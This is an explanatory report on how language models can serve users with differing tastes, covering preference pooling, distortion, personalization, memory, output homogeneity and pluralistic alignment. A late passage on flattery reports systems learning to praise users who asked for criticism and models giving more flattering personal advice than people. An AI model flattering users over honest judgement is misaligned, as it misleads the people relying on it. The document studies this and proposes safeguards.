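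People also described more when they had fewer suggestions to choose from, even without using the box. With one suggestion, they typed about a word and a half more of their sentence before asking for help, though this difference was only just statistically significant. They were also less likely to ask at the start of a new sentence. The extra words showed the AI model where the sentence was going. Dong and colleagues' model predicts the same adjustment, because users should send a more precise message when choosing becomes harder.

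These results fit the calculation for short phrases, where considering another option takes less than a second. They don't show that people would rather read three reports than write a better request. Users may also accept suggestions that don't improve the text. Current models understand instructions much better than GPT-3 did, but users still have to interrupt their writing to give instructions.

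### Describing some features and choosing others

A user can easily state how long a speech should be, but its tone is easier to recognise than to describe. In an extension of their model, Dong and colleagues divide the features into two groups that take different amounts of effort to describe. The user should describe the features that take less effort, and the system should offer options that vary in the others.

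This greatly reduces the number of options needed. Suppose nine of the 15 dimensions are easy to describe and six are not. The rough formula gives 1.96³, or about eight, as the number of options a user needs to reach a match of 0.7 in those six by choosing alone, compared with 156 for all 15. The formula's estimate is especially low with so few dimensions, and an exact calculation gives nearly 20 options for the six, compared with about 500 for all 15.

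The system therefore needs to keep the features the user stated fixed. If a user asks for a five-minute speech and gets drafts of three, five and ten minutes, two are useless whatever their tone. The system can also use short samples to show features that are hard to describe, such as tone. Four 50-word openings in different tones take 50 seconds to read, an eighth of the time four full drafts would take.

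The table applies these estimates to common kinds of output. The numbers of options are starting points for testing with users.

| Output | Time to judge one more option | How to divide the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases suggested while typing | Under a second | Use the text so far as the description and show about three |
| Names and headlines | One to three seconds | Ask for a one-line description, then show about ten that clearly differ |
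| Pictures, colours and logos | A few seconds at most | Have the user name the subject, then choose from a few at a time over several rounds |
| Tickets and products | A few seconds in a table | Ask for firm limits such as price, then show a short list that varies in other ways |
| Short emails and opening paragraphs | About 12 seconds | Ask for the facts, then show two to four that differ in tone |
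| Speeches and letters | About 100 seconds | Ask for facts and length, let the user choose a tone from short samples, then write one or two drafts |
| Research reports | 12 minutes or more | Ask about scope and purpose first, then write one report |
| Code that tests can check | None for the user, if software runs the tests | Have the user describe the required behaviour, let the tests choose, and show one version |

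## What is lost when everyone gets the same answer

Two people who type "write a retirement speech" may want very different speeches, but a single-answer model will give them much the same one. When people prefer different responses to the same request, researchers call it preference heterogeneity. How much it matters depends on how much people disagree, whether preference training hides the disagreement, and how much users would gain from different answers.

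### How much people disagree about the same prompt

Researchers can measure disagreement directly only if several people judge the same answers to the same prompt. Many studies instead use data from Arena, a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each prompt there gets only one vote.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared these rankings with the one based on everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 when they calculated the rankings with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and 0.04 when they used the formula that reward models use. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The team concludes that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

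These correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement. Each user compared about 59 pairs of answers drawn from 20 models, so each model came up about six times. Six votes can't reliably distinguish a model that someone likes 60 percent of the time from one they like 40 percent. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also suggests that the personal rankings are unstable. The users also wrote different prompts, and a programmer and a novelist might rank models differently without disagreeing about any particular answer.

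People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again 74 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better. Two people with identical tastes would presumably disagree about as often, so a disagreement between two people doesn't prove that their tastes differ.

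Some differences in what people prefer are real, though. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared pairs of stories. They all agreed when one story was clearly better, but they often split when the differences were subtle, partly because some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected judgements from several people on the same prompts and found that human preferences varied much more than the answers of many leading models.

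Users reveal part of this variation in their prompts. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), rewriting a prompt to suit a particular kind of user, such as a beginner or an AI researcher, often changed which model did better, while neutral rewording mostly didn't. A model can therefore adapt to some differences in taste using only the prompt.

### When votes pick the wrong answer

Suppose a model can give one of two answers, and two groups of users value them differently:

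| | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 percent of users | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40, even though B is worth far more on average. The votes don't show that the majority would lose only 0.1 by getting B, while the minority loses 0.9 by getting A.

Giving each group its favourite answer would raise the average by 0.36, to 0.76. Switching everyone from A to B would achieve 0.30 of that improvement, so in this example choosing the wrong single answer does much more harm than giving everyone the same answer.

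Inconsistent voters can make the result better. People choose less consistently when they care less, so some of the 60 percent who slightly prefer A will vote for B by chance. If the minority always votes for B, then B wins when the majority picks A less than five times in six (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). Someone who picks A five times in six would repeat their own choice 72 percent of the time. In the repeat test, people with slight preferences did so only 59 percent of the time, so B might well win a real vote.

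*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem as one of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they badly need.

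Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives, so the ranking can depend on which other answers the raters see. If we add to the example an answer C that the majority values at 0.4 and the minority at 0.9, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, for an average of 60 percent. B gets 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. Adding C therefore makes B win, even though nobody likes C best.

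They also prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value from such comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it uses. Pooling works if the differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every answer. That might be roughly true of tired or careless raters, but it isn't true of the students who need the grant.

Developers can look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores instead of one, then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. The answers explained 89 percent when raters had judged helpfulness, 77 percent when they had judged harmlessness, and 53 percent when the team mixed the two sets of ratings. The drop showed that raters had been following different goals, even though the reward model had no record of which goal each rater had followed.

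### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much pooling can reduce average value. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to the average value of the policy that training produces. If consistent voters choose A in the example above, the ratio is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75.

They assume that people choose between two answers by the formula used in reward models, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. Values run from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. When β is 5, people choose that answer 62 percent of the time if the values differ by 0.1, and 99 percent of the time if they differ by 1.

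Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special answer is then worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08. But the 20 percent vote for the special answer almost every time, while the 80 percent vote against it only 62 percent of the time, so it gets almost exactly half the votes against any other answer. Every other pair is also tied, so the votes can't show that the special answer is worth two and a half times as much on average as any other.

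Standard preference training can do worse than this limit. When β is large, its worst case is at least about twice as bad. It can be far worse when developers also keep the model close to its starting version, as they usually do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote.

These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't measure how often real preferences come close to them. The same analysis applies to Arena's leaderboard, which combines votes with the same formula. The top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

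The limits assume that everyone gets the same mix of answers. If two equally large groups each value only their own favourite answer, worth 1 to them, any mix of the two favourites given to everyone has an average value of 0.5. Giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested a method that can serve known groups differently, using people's ratings of four coffees. When Nash learning chose one mix for everyone, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78 percent of the value of its best coffee. With the new method, the distortion was 1.08, and the group got about 93 percent. The method has no such advantage if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their tastes, and a single answer loses little if nearly everyone has the same favourite.

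### What users would gain from personal answers

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, November 2026) estimated the gain from personalizing chat models' answers. It used 128,317 English-language Arena comparisons covering 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025.

Their choice model assumes that an answer's value to a user depends on its accuracy, 13 features of its style, the prompt and the model that wrote it. Different users weight these differently. Few votes could be traced to the same user, so the team estimated how the weights vary across the population instead of estimating each person's weights. Another language model scored every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10.

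Users valued accuracy most. The average user would pick an answer scored 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one scored 3 in 73 percent of cases. Smaller errors mattered less, and users would pick a perfectly accurate answer over one scored 7 only 57 percent of the time. They would pick an answer one standard deviation longer than another 60 percent of the time.

Users often had opposite tastes in style. The average user would prefer an answer with a table to the same answer without one 54 percent of the time, but 42 percent of users would rather not have the table, and 46 percent disliked emoji.

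The team then collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts. It created 1,000 simulated users with tastes drawn from the estimated population and used the choice model to predict which answers they would prefer. The baseline gave everyone the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models on average.

The simulations tested both routing (sending a request to one of several models or picking among their answers) and steering (describing the user's tastes in a model's instructions).

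| What the system does | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Picks among ten models' answers, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Gives each user one model for all prompts, knowing their tastes | 55% |
| Picks among ten models' answers, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Picks among ten models' answers, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| Describes the user's tastes to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% |
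| Picks among original and steered answers from six models | 77% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 100 prompts. A system that always returned the baseline answer would score 50 percent.

Most of the benefit of routing came from information about the user. The system given only the prompt replaced the baseline answer 39 percent of the time, while the one also given the user's tastes replaced it 71 percent of the time. Users preferred the latter system's replacements in 71 percent of cases. That system often chose models with lower benchmark scores, which averaged 63 on an index of model capability, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

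A company can get much of this benefit from a single model. When the system had information about the user's tastes and picked among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 61 percent of the time and achieved about two-thirds of the gain from using ten models. When it had only the prompt, picking among ten Gemini answers worked slightly better than picking among one answer from each of ten models, so using different models helped only when the system had information about the user.

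Generating ten answers to show one takes a lot of compute, so Fradkin and colleagues also tested a router, which picks a model before any answer is generated. A router that used only the prompt did no better than the baseline. Adding the user's tastes, learned from 40 choices, raised the win rate to 54 percent. Picking in advance is hard partly because one model's answers to the same prompt vary in value about as much as the advantage the router has to predict.

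Users who steer the model by telling it what they want need to read only one answer. The team turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a preference for concise answers. The steered answers beat new answers generated without instructions 68 percent of the time for the user they were meant for, but only 49 percent of the time for the average user. The instructions therefore tailored the answers to one person without making them better in general.

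The figures are predictions, and no real user voted on a routed or steered answer. Links accounted for 42 percent of the gain from steering, and the choice model counts a link in an answer's favor whether or not the link works. If links had no value, steering would win 61 percent of the time and routing 64 percent. The answers come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the gains could differ with current models.

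The simulations also assume that a person's tastes stay the same from one request to the next. Few votes are linked to any one person, so the data can't show whether someone always dislikes tables or just disliked one that day. If tastes change as easily as the repeat test suggests, a system that learns from past choices will gain less than predicted.

### Why people settle for an average answer

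Users can ask for something closer to their taste, but that takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models how much effort is worthwhile and what happens when everyone weighs effort this way.

In their model, a user's taste is a point on a scale, such as how formal they like their writing. The AI starts with the bell curve of tastes across the population and gets the user's approximate position on it from their message. It then returns a weighted average of that position and the population's average taste, giving the message more weight if it is more precise. With no message, it returns the population average.

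The user wants to minimise

(distance between output and taste)² + λ × information in the message

where λ is the effort of conveying one unit of information. Users can also do the task themselves, which gives them exactly what they want at a fixed cost. The table works out the best choice for users at different distances from the average, in standard deviations. It uses one of the paper's examples, with λ = 1 and a cost of 1.4 for working alone.

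| Distance from the average taste | Best choice | Average output | Mismatch | Effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | Describe their taste | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 3 | Describe their taste | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Work alone | 5 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

About 61 percent of users accept the default in this example. People with unusual tastes lose the most overall, but mainly through the effort of describing what they want. The output fits worst for people just under 0.87 standard deviations from the average taste, who are just close enough to it that describing their own isn't worth the trouble.

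Even people who describe their taste to the AI get something closer to the average than they wanted. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than people's tastes do, and that this gap widens as tastes become harder to describe. Better ways of conveying preferences would therefore keep outputs more varied as well as save time.

The effect can grow if developers train the next AI on these outputs. The new AI learns a narrower range of preferences, so people with unusual tastes have to explain more, and some stop bothering. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, the outputs eventually become identical. People who give up on the AI and work alone prevent this, because their work restores variety to the training data.

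The model also covers an AI whose default is off-centre, for example because its developers lean to one side politically. Users who accept the default inherit the bias, and those who describe their own views correct it only partly. A small bias barely changes users' average satisfaction, so complaints may not reveal it.

All of this is theory, and it assumes that users know exactly what they want. Someone who forms a taste by looking at the default won't feel any loss, but their work will still resemble everyone else's. Some evidence suggests that the drift happens in practice. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI help made short stories more creative but also more alike.

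### Choices made by agents

The drift could be stronger when an AI agent chooses for someone, because the person may never see the alternatives. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own choices with those made by agents.

The first study used old data from 1,000 US Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised one had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair, which represents the user's existing interests but not which of the two pages they would choose.

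In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts, making 12,097 choices in total. Two AI agents chose from the same lists: a generic one, and a personalised one that had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' choices differed from the human comparison. Distinctiveness is higher when someone's choices are less popular with other people. Variety of topics is higher when one person's choices are spread over more categories.

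| Study | Agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages | Generic | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Facebook pages | Personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Films, books and podcasts | Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts | Personalised | +0.74 | No clear difference |

The generic agents chose more popular things in both studies. The effect was very large for films, books and podcasts, as one would expect from agents that had no information about each person and so no basis for choosing differently. Personalised agents avoided most of this shift towards popular items, and in the second study they chose less popular items than people did. But they tended to narrow each person's range. They reduced the variety of topics the most in the Facebook study, and in the second study they scored 0.18 standard deviations below people on another measure of variety.

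An unusual choice can still be the wrong one. In the second study, people who picked unusual films themselves were generally no more likely than other people to get unusual picks from their agent. The main exception was agents that had seen people's actual choices of the same kind, but these agents also narrowed people's range more. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an agent explores.

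The researchers didn't ask people whether they liked what the agents chose. A narrower selection may suit someone who wants a reliable film for a Friday night, but it could be a loss if an agent picks everything they watch for a year.

### The case for one answer

Many requests leave little room for differences in taste. The cube root of 27 is 3 for everyone, and users can disagree only about how much explanation to add. Even when tastes matter, people still dislike errors and prefer clearly better work. A company that can either make its model more accurate or let users choose between tables and plain text should usually start with accuracy.

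A single answer also takes the least time to read, and users can correct it. At the speeds given earlier, reading one 400-word answer takes 100 seconds, reading two takes 200, and a follow-up adds 140. If one follow-up fixes a poor answer, showing one answer is faster on average unless more than 71 percent of users need the follow-up. Users in the ThoughtTrace study rarely had to repeat a request, which suggests correction often works.

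Correction works less well for people who don't know what is missing, or who notice it but don't say so, like the traveller in that study who never mentioned the conference. If an agent acts without showing its choices, users have no chance to correct them.

The same users also have to correct the answers again and again. If 20 percent of users need a follow-up, the average time per request is 128 seconds, much less than 200. But if the default never suits those 20 percent, one of them who makes ten requests a day spends an extra 23 minutes fixing the answers. A few saved instructions could spare such users much of that work.

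## Training and adapting models to serve different preferences

Users can correct a model that gives only one answer, but they have to do it one request at a time. Developers can do some of that work beforehand by training a model to give more varied answers or by adapting its answers to each person. They first need to decide what it means for one model to serve people who disagree.

### Three aims

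*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A model with steerable pluralism answers from whichever viewpoint the user requests. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

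Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. In an imaginary survey, 70 percent of people say no, 20 percent say it depends on how the animals lived, and 10 percent say yes.

| Aim | What the user would read |
|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains all three views |
| Steerable | For a user who asks for a Buddhist view, an answer that argues from the harm to animals and leaves out other approaches |
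| Distributional | One view, picked at random: seven users in ten would read that eating meat is acceptable, two that it depends, and one that it is wrong |

At about 130 words per view, the Overton answer takes 100 seconds to read and the others take about 33 seconds each. Steering is quick for users who know which view they want, while the Overton answer suits users who are still deciding.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks such as simulating survey responses. It is little help to someone with a single question, who would get one view at random. It is also a poor way to produce candidate outputs, because four random answers would leave out a view held by 10 percent of people about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

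Each aim also requires a judgement that developers may get wrong. If they count too many views as reasonable, an Overton answer can create a false balance between strong and weak positions. Steering towards a broad group can produce a stereotype of it. Distributional pluralism requires developers to choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to serve diverse preferences should state whose preferences define success. A model can predict one user's taste accurately and still represent a population's disagreements badly.

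### Why preference training narrows a model's answers

Preference training raises the average score of a model's answers, so it favours the top-scoring answer even when the runner-up is nearly as good. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect. With a penalty of strength k, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/k), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. When k is 0.1, scoring only 0.2 higher than a rival multiplies an answer's probability relative to that rival by about seven.

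Raters' liking for familiar text narrows the answers further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and express it as

score = usefulness + α × log(starting probability)

If α is above zero, raters give higher scores to text that the model was already likely to produce. The team estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and got 0.57 with one starting model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so α may partly reflect a preference for better writing.

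When several answers are equally useful, training raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/k. Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the power is 3, training changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

When training has narrowed a model's answers, sampling more of them is an inefficient way to recover the lost variety. Four jokes from the starting model include 2.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.7 for the trained model, which has to produce ten jokes to reach 2.2. If these were 400-word drafts, the user would have to read for 17 minutes instead of 7 to get about as many different drafts to choose from.

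*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. It also found that training a model on example answers instead of preferences can make its answers too uniform or too varied, but further training on example answers can correct either fault.

### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each model answered every request 50 times. The team represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and used these lists to measure how similar the answers were, with a score of 1 meaning practically identical.

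In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Users who consult a second model may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers on the same subject will score higher than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a better baseline by measuring the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These answers typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study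 scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

The scores also don't show that models are more repetitive than people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might answer similarly. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI models had written most of the submissions.

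### Asking for several answers at once

Jiang and colleagues want developers to address repetition in training, because otherwise users have to find and set up remedies themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can reword prompts for users. This helped somewhat in their tests. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, down from 48 percent. The number of different ideas didn't reliably increase, and they didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

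Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. A typical prompt requests five answers and can specify that each should have a probability below 10 percent. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when asked for a spread of jokes, it tends to give something closer to the range it learned before preference training. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before that training.

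The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list of all the answers usually worked about as well on simple questions. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain list achieved 90 percent coverage and the version with probabilities achieved 84 percent. In both versions, the model can avoid repeating earlier answers because they are in the same text. It cannot do this when the software draws each answer separately.

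A product can filter the list of candidate outputs before showing it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that quality drops when one request asks for too many.

### Giving raters a real choice

Raters can't teach a model to prefer an answer they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular answer. If raters are shown only secular answers, their ratings can't reflect this difference.

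Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. People chose between answers that leaned towards religious tradition or secular reason, or towards security or self-expression. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular reason and self-expression, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The true figure may be higher, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3.

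When a model generated four answers separately, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When the team instead asked the model for four answers representing "diverse values" in one reply, the figure was 60 percent. Generating 16 answers separately would raise the figure to only 48 percent, assuming each answer had the same independent chance of reflecting traditional values. At 400 words each, 16 answers would also take 27 minutes to read, compared with 7 minutes for four.

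The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. In automated tests, models learned preferences for all four kinds of values better from one model's varied answers than from ordinary answers by 21 models. Paid raters bear the burden of reading answers that really differ, and users get a model trained on better information about people's preferences.

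### Rewarding the whole set

In the earlier example, 60 percent of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the rest value A at 0.1 and B at 1. Suppose a model also writes a reworded copy of B. If training scores answers one at a time, B and its copy each average 0.70 and A averages 0.40, so the two highest-scoring answers are B and its copy.

Training could instead score a set by how much each user values their favourite answer in it. B and its copy still score 0.70, because nobody gains from the copy. A and B score 0.76, because each group finds the answer it prefers. Showing the second answer is worthwhile only if the extra 0.06 outweighs the time users spend reading it.

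In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in a similar way. The model wrote several different answers in one reply and earned a reward for each correct one. When a question had only one correct answer, the model earned the reward if its set included that answer. To apply the method to preferences, a developer would reward each answer that suits the user instead of each correct answer.

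On medical cases with three diagnoses each, the trained model scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for three answers drawn from a model trained to give one. It also used 43 percent fewer tokens. But its first diagnosis was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single answer from the other model, so someone who read only the first answer would have been worse off. On coding tasks, the first answer improved too.

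Puri and colleagues tested the method only on diagnosis, question answering and code, where software can check the answers. To apply it to preferences, developers would need many people's opinions of the same answers. Community Alignment provides some of these opinions, with 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people judged.

### Learning one person's weights

A developer who knows what each user likes can show one answer instead of several. Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too many ratings. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that people's tastes combine the same few components in different amounts. As in UserAlign, a user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's scores on these components.

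Suppose there are two components, brevity and use of examples, and software scores two answers from 0 to 10 on each.

| | Brevity | Examples | Score for Ana (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Score for Ben (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Answer B | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Ana should get answer A and Ben answer B. A leads by 2.4 points for Ana, so she would choose it 92 percent of the time under the usual formula for comparisons.

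The system learns the components from the choices of many people, so a new user only has to make enough choices to set the weights. It picks the pairs of answers for which the user's choice is hardest to predict. In simulations, 15 pairs picked this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to set their weights, then compared 15 adapted answers with GPT-4o's normal ones. They preferred the adapted answers 67 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Reading 15 pairs of 400-word answers takes a user 50 minutes, or about 12 minutes if the answers are 100 words long.

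The system's estimate of the weights may also be wrong. In the example, the better answer changes when the weight on brevity passes 0.5. If the system estimates Ana's weight at 0.55 but her true weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the estimate doesn't establish which answer is better for her. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating such estimates as certain. A system that tracked the uncertainty could ask Ana another question before choosing.

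A larger test suggests that individual weights may add less than developers hope. *PRISM-X* (2026) had real users compare several versions of a model. They preferred versions trained on people's ratings to both the standard model and a version given a written description of the user. But training on each user's own ratings did only slightly better than training on the pooled ratings of a diverse group. Developers might therefore get much of the benefit by recruiting more varied raters, which requires no effort from users.

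### Written profiles and memory

Many chat products instead store text about the user and add it to each request. Users can write this profile themselves, or the system can build it from earlier conversations, a feature usually called memory. A 40-word profile takes about a minute and a half to write and can stay useful for months. The earlier simulations of steering suggest that even four short instructions about style can help a lot. Memory takes no effort at first, but a user who wants to check 100 stored notes of 15 words each needs six minutes to read them.

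In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to requests from their own ChatGPT accounts. Some answers were written using the memories from those accounts, and others were written without them.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
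| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Memory didn't help overall, and pushing the model to use it more made things worse. The software had picked requests for which memory changed the answer a lot, so the effect in either direction is probably smaller in everyday use. Results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred answers with memory 48 to 37 percent for Claude Opus 5, but preferred answers without it 60 to 31 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

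Developers who rely on automatic evaluation could easily miss this. A language model used as a judge matched people's clear preferences only 60 percent of the time, and it chose answers with memory much more often than people did.

A longer experiment also found few benefits. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. For one group, the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile from a survey, and for a third it had neither. People noticed the personalisation but didn't find the chatbot more useful or its replies more appropriate. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take its advice. The chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to use at that point, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off.

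These results don't contradict the 67 percent that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because their system learned style preferences, which apply to most answers, whereas a fact about someone's job or family matters only occasionally. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who asked for a gift for a cat. The model's memories included words such as "reunion" and "lively", which pushed its suggestions towards a party.

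### Flattery, privacy and lasting mistakes

A system that learns from people's choices may learn to flatter them, as with the user who asked for blunt criticism of a business plan but kept picking praise. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which language models gave more flattering personal advice than people did, and such advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. Suppose a flattering review of the plan scores 9 for agreeableness and 2 for accuracy, while an honest one scores 3 and 9. With weights of 0.6 on agreeableness and 0.4 on accuracy, the flattering review scores higher, 6.2 to 5.4. If the developer sets a minimum weight of 0.5 on accuracy, the two weights become equal and the honest review scores higher, 6.0 to 5.5. Users could then choose a gentler tone but not a false verdict, provided the software estimates accuracy well.

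Personalisation may also narrow what people see. Researchers have long worried about this in recommender systems, and agents with personal profiles reduced the variety of people's choices in the study by Matz and colleagues. But the alternative is often a model that gives a single answer and already leaves out many views. A reasonable compromise is to adapt length, layout and tone freely, but include other views on contested questions even when the system can guess which one the user holds.

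Memory also affects privacy, because it gives companies more to store and may lead people to reveal more. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details in people's messages rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and 0.25 with memory. People in the memory group didn't report sharing more than others, so they may not have noticed that they were. A profile of style preferences avoids most of this privacy risk, since "short answers, no tables" reveals very little about a person.

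A wrong guess stored in a profile can affect hundreds of answers. Someone who once asked about baby food for a friend might get parenting advice for months without knowing why. The usual remedy is to let users see and edit their profiles. This works better if each entry shows the conversation it came from and expires unless the user keeps it. Users could also review only the new entries, since three a week take about ten seconds to read.

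But users may approve an entry without realising how it will change the answers they get. A button that regenerates an answer without the profile would let users see the difference, as participants in the memory study could.

### Answers that cover too much

A model that covers every reasonable view doesn't have to guess the user's own, but the user has more to read. Models can also have trouble giving only one view when that is all the user wants. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this with 1,024 questions based on physics, biology and history textbooks. A student might ask for an economic explanation of the fall of Rome and also get military, political and religious ones.

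Researchers measured what share of the lines of reasoning in an answer belonged to the perspective the question asked for. An answer that included every line of reasoning would score 41 percent. GPT-5 scored 49 percent even when it received only documents that supported the requested perspective. Explicitly telling it to leave out other perspectives raised its score to 52 percent, but the same instruction slightly lowered the scores of three other models. More reasoning effort didn't help. Shorter answers weren't better focused, because the models squeezed several perspectives into less space.

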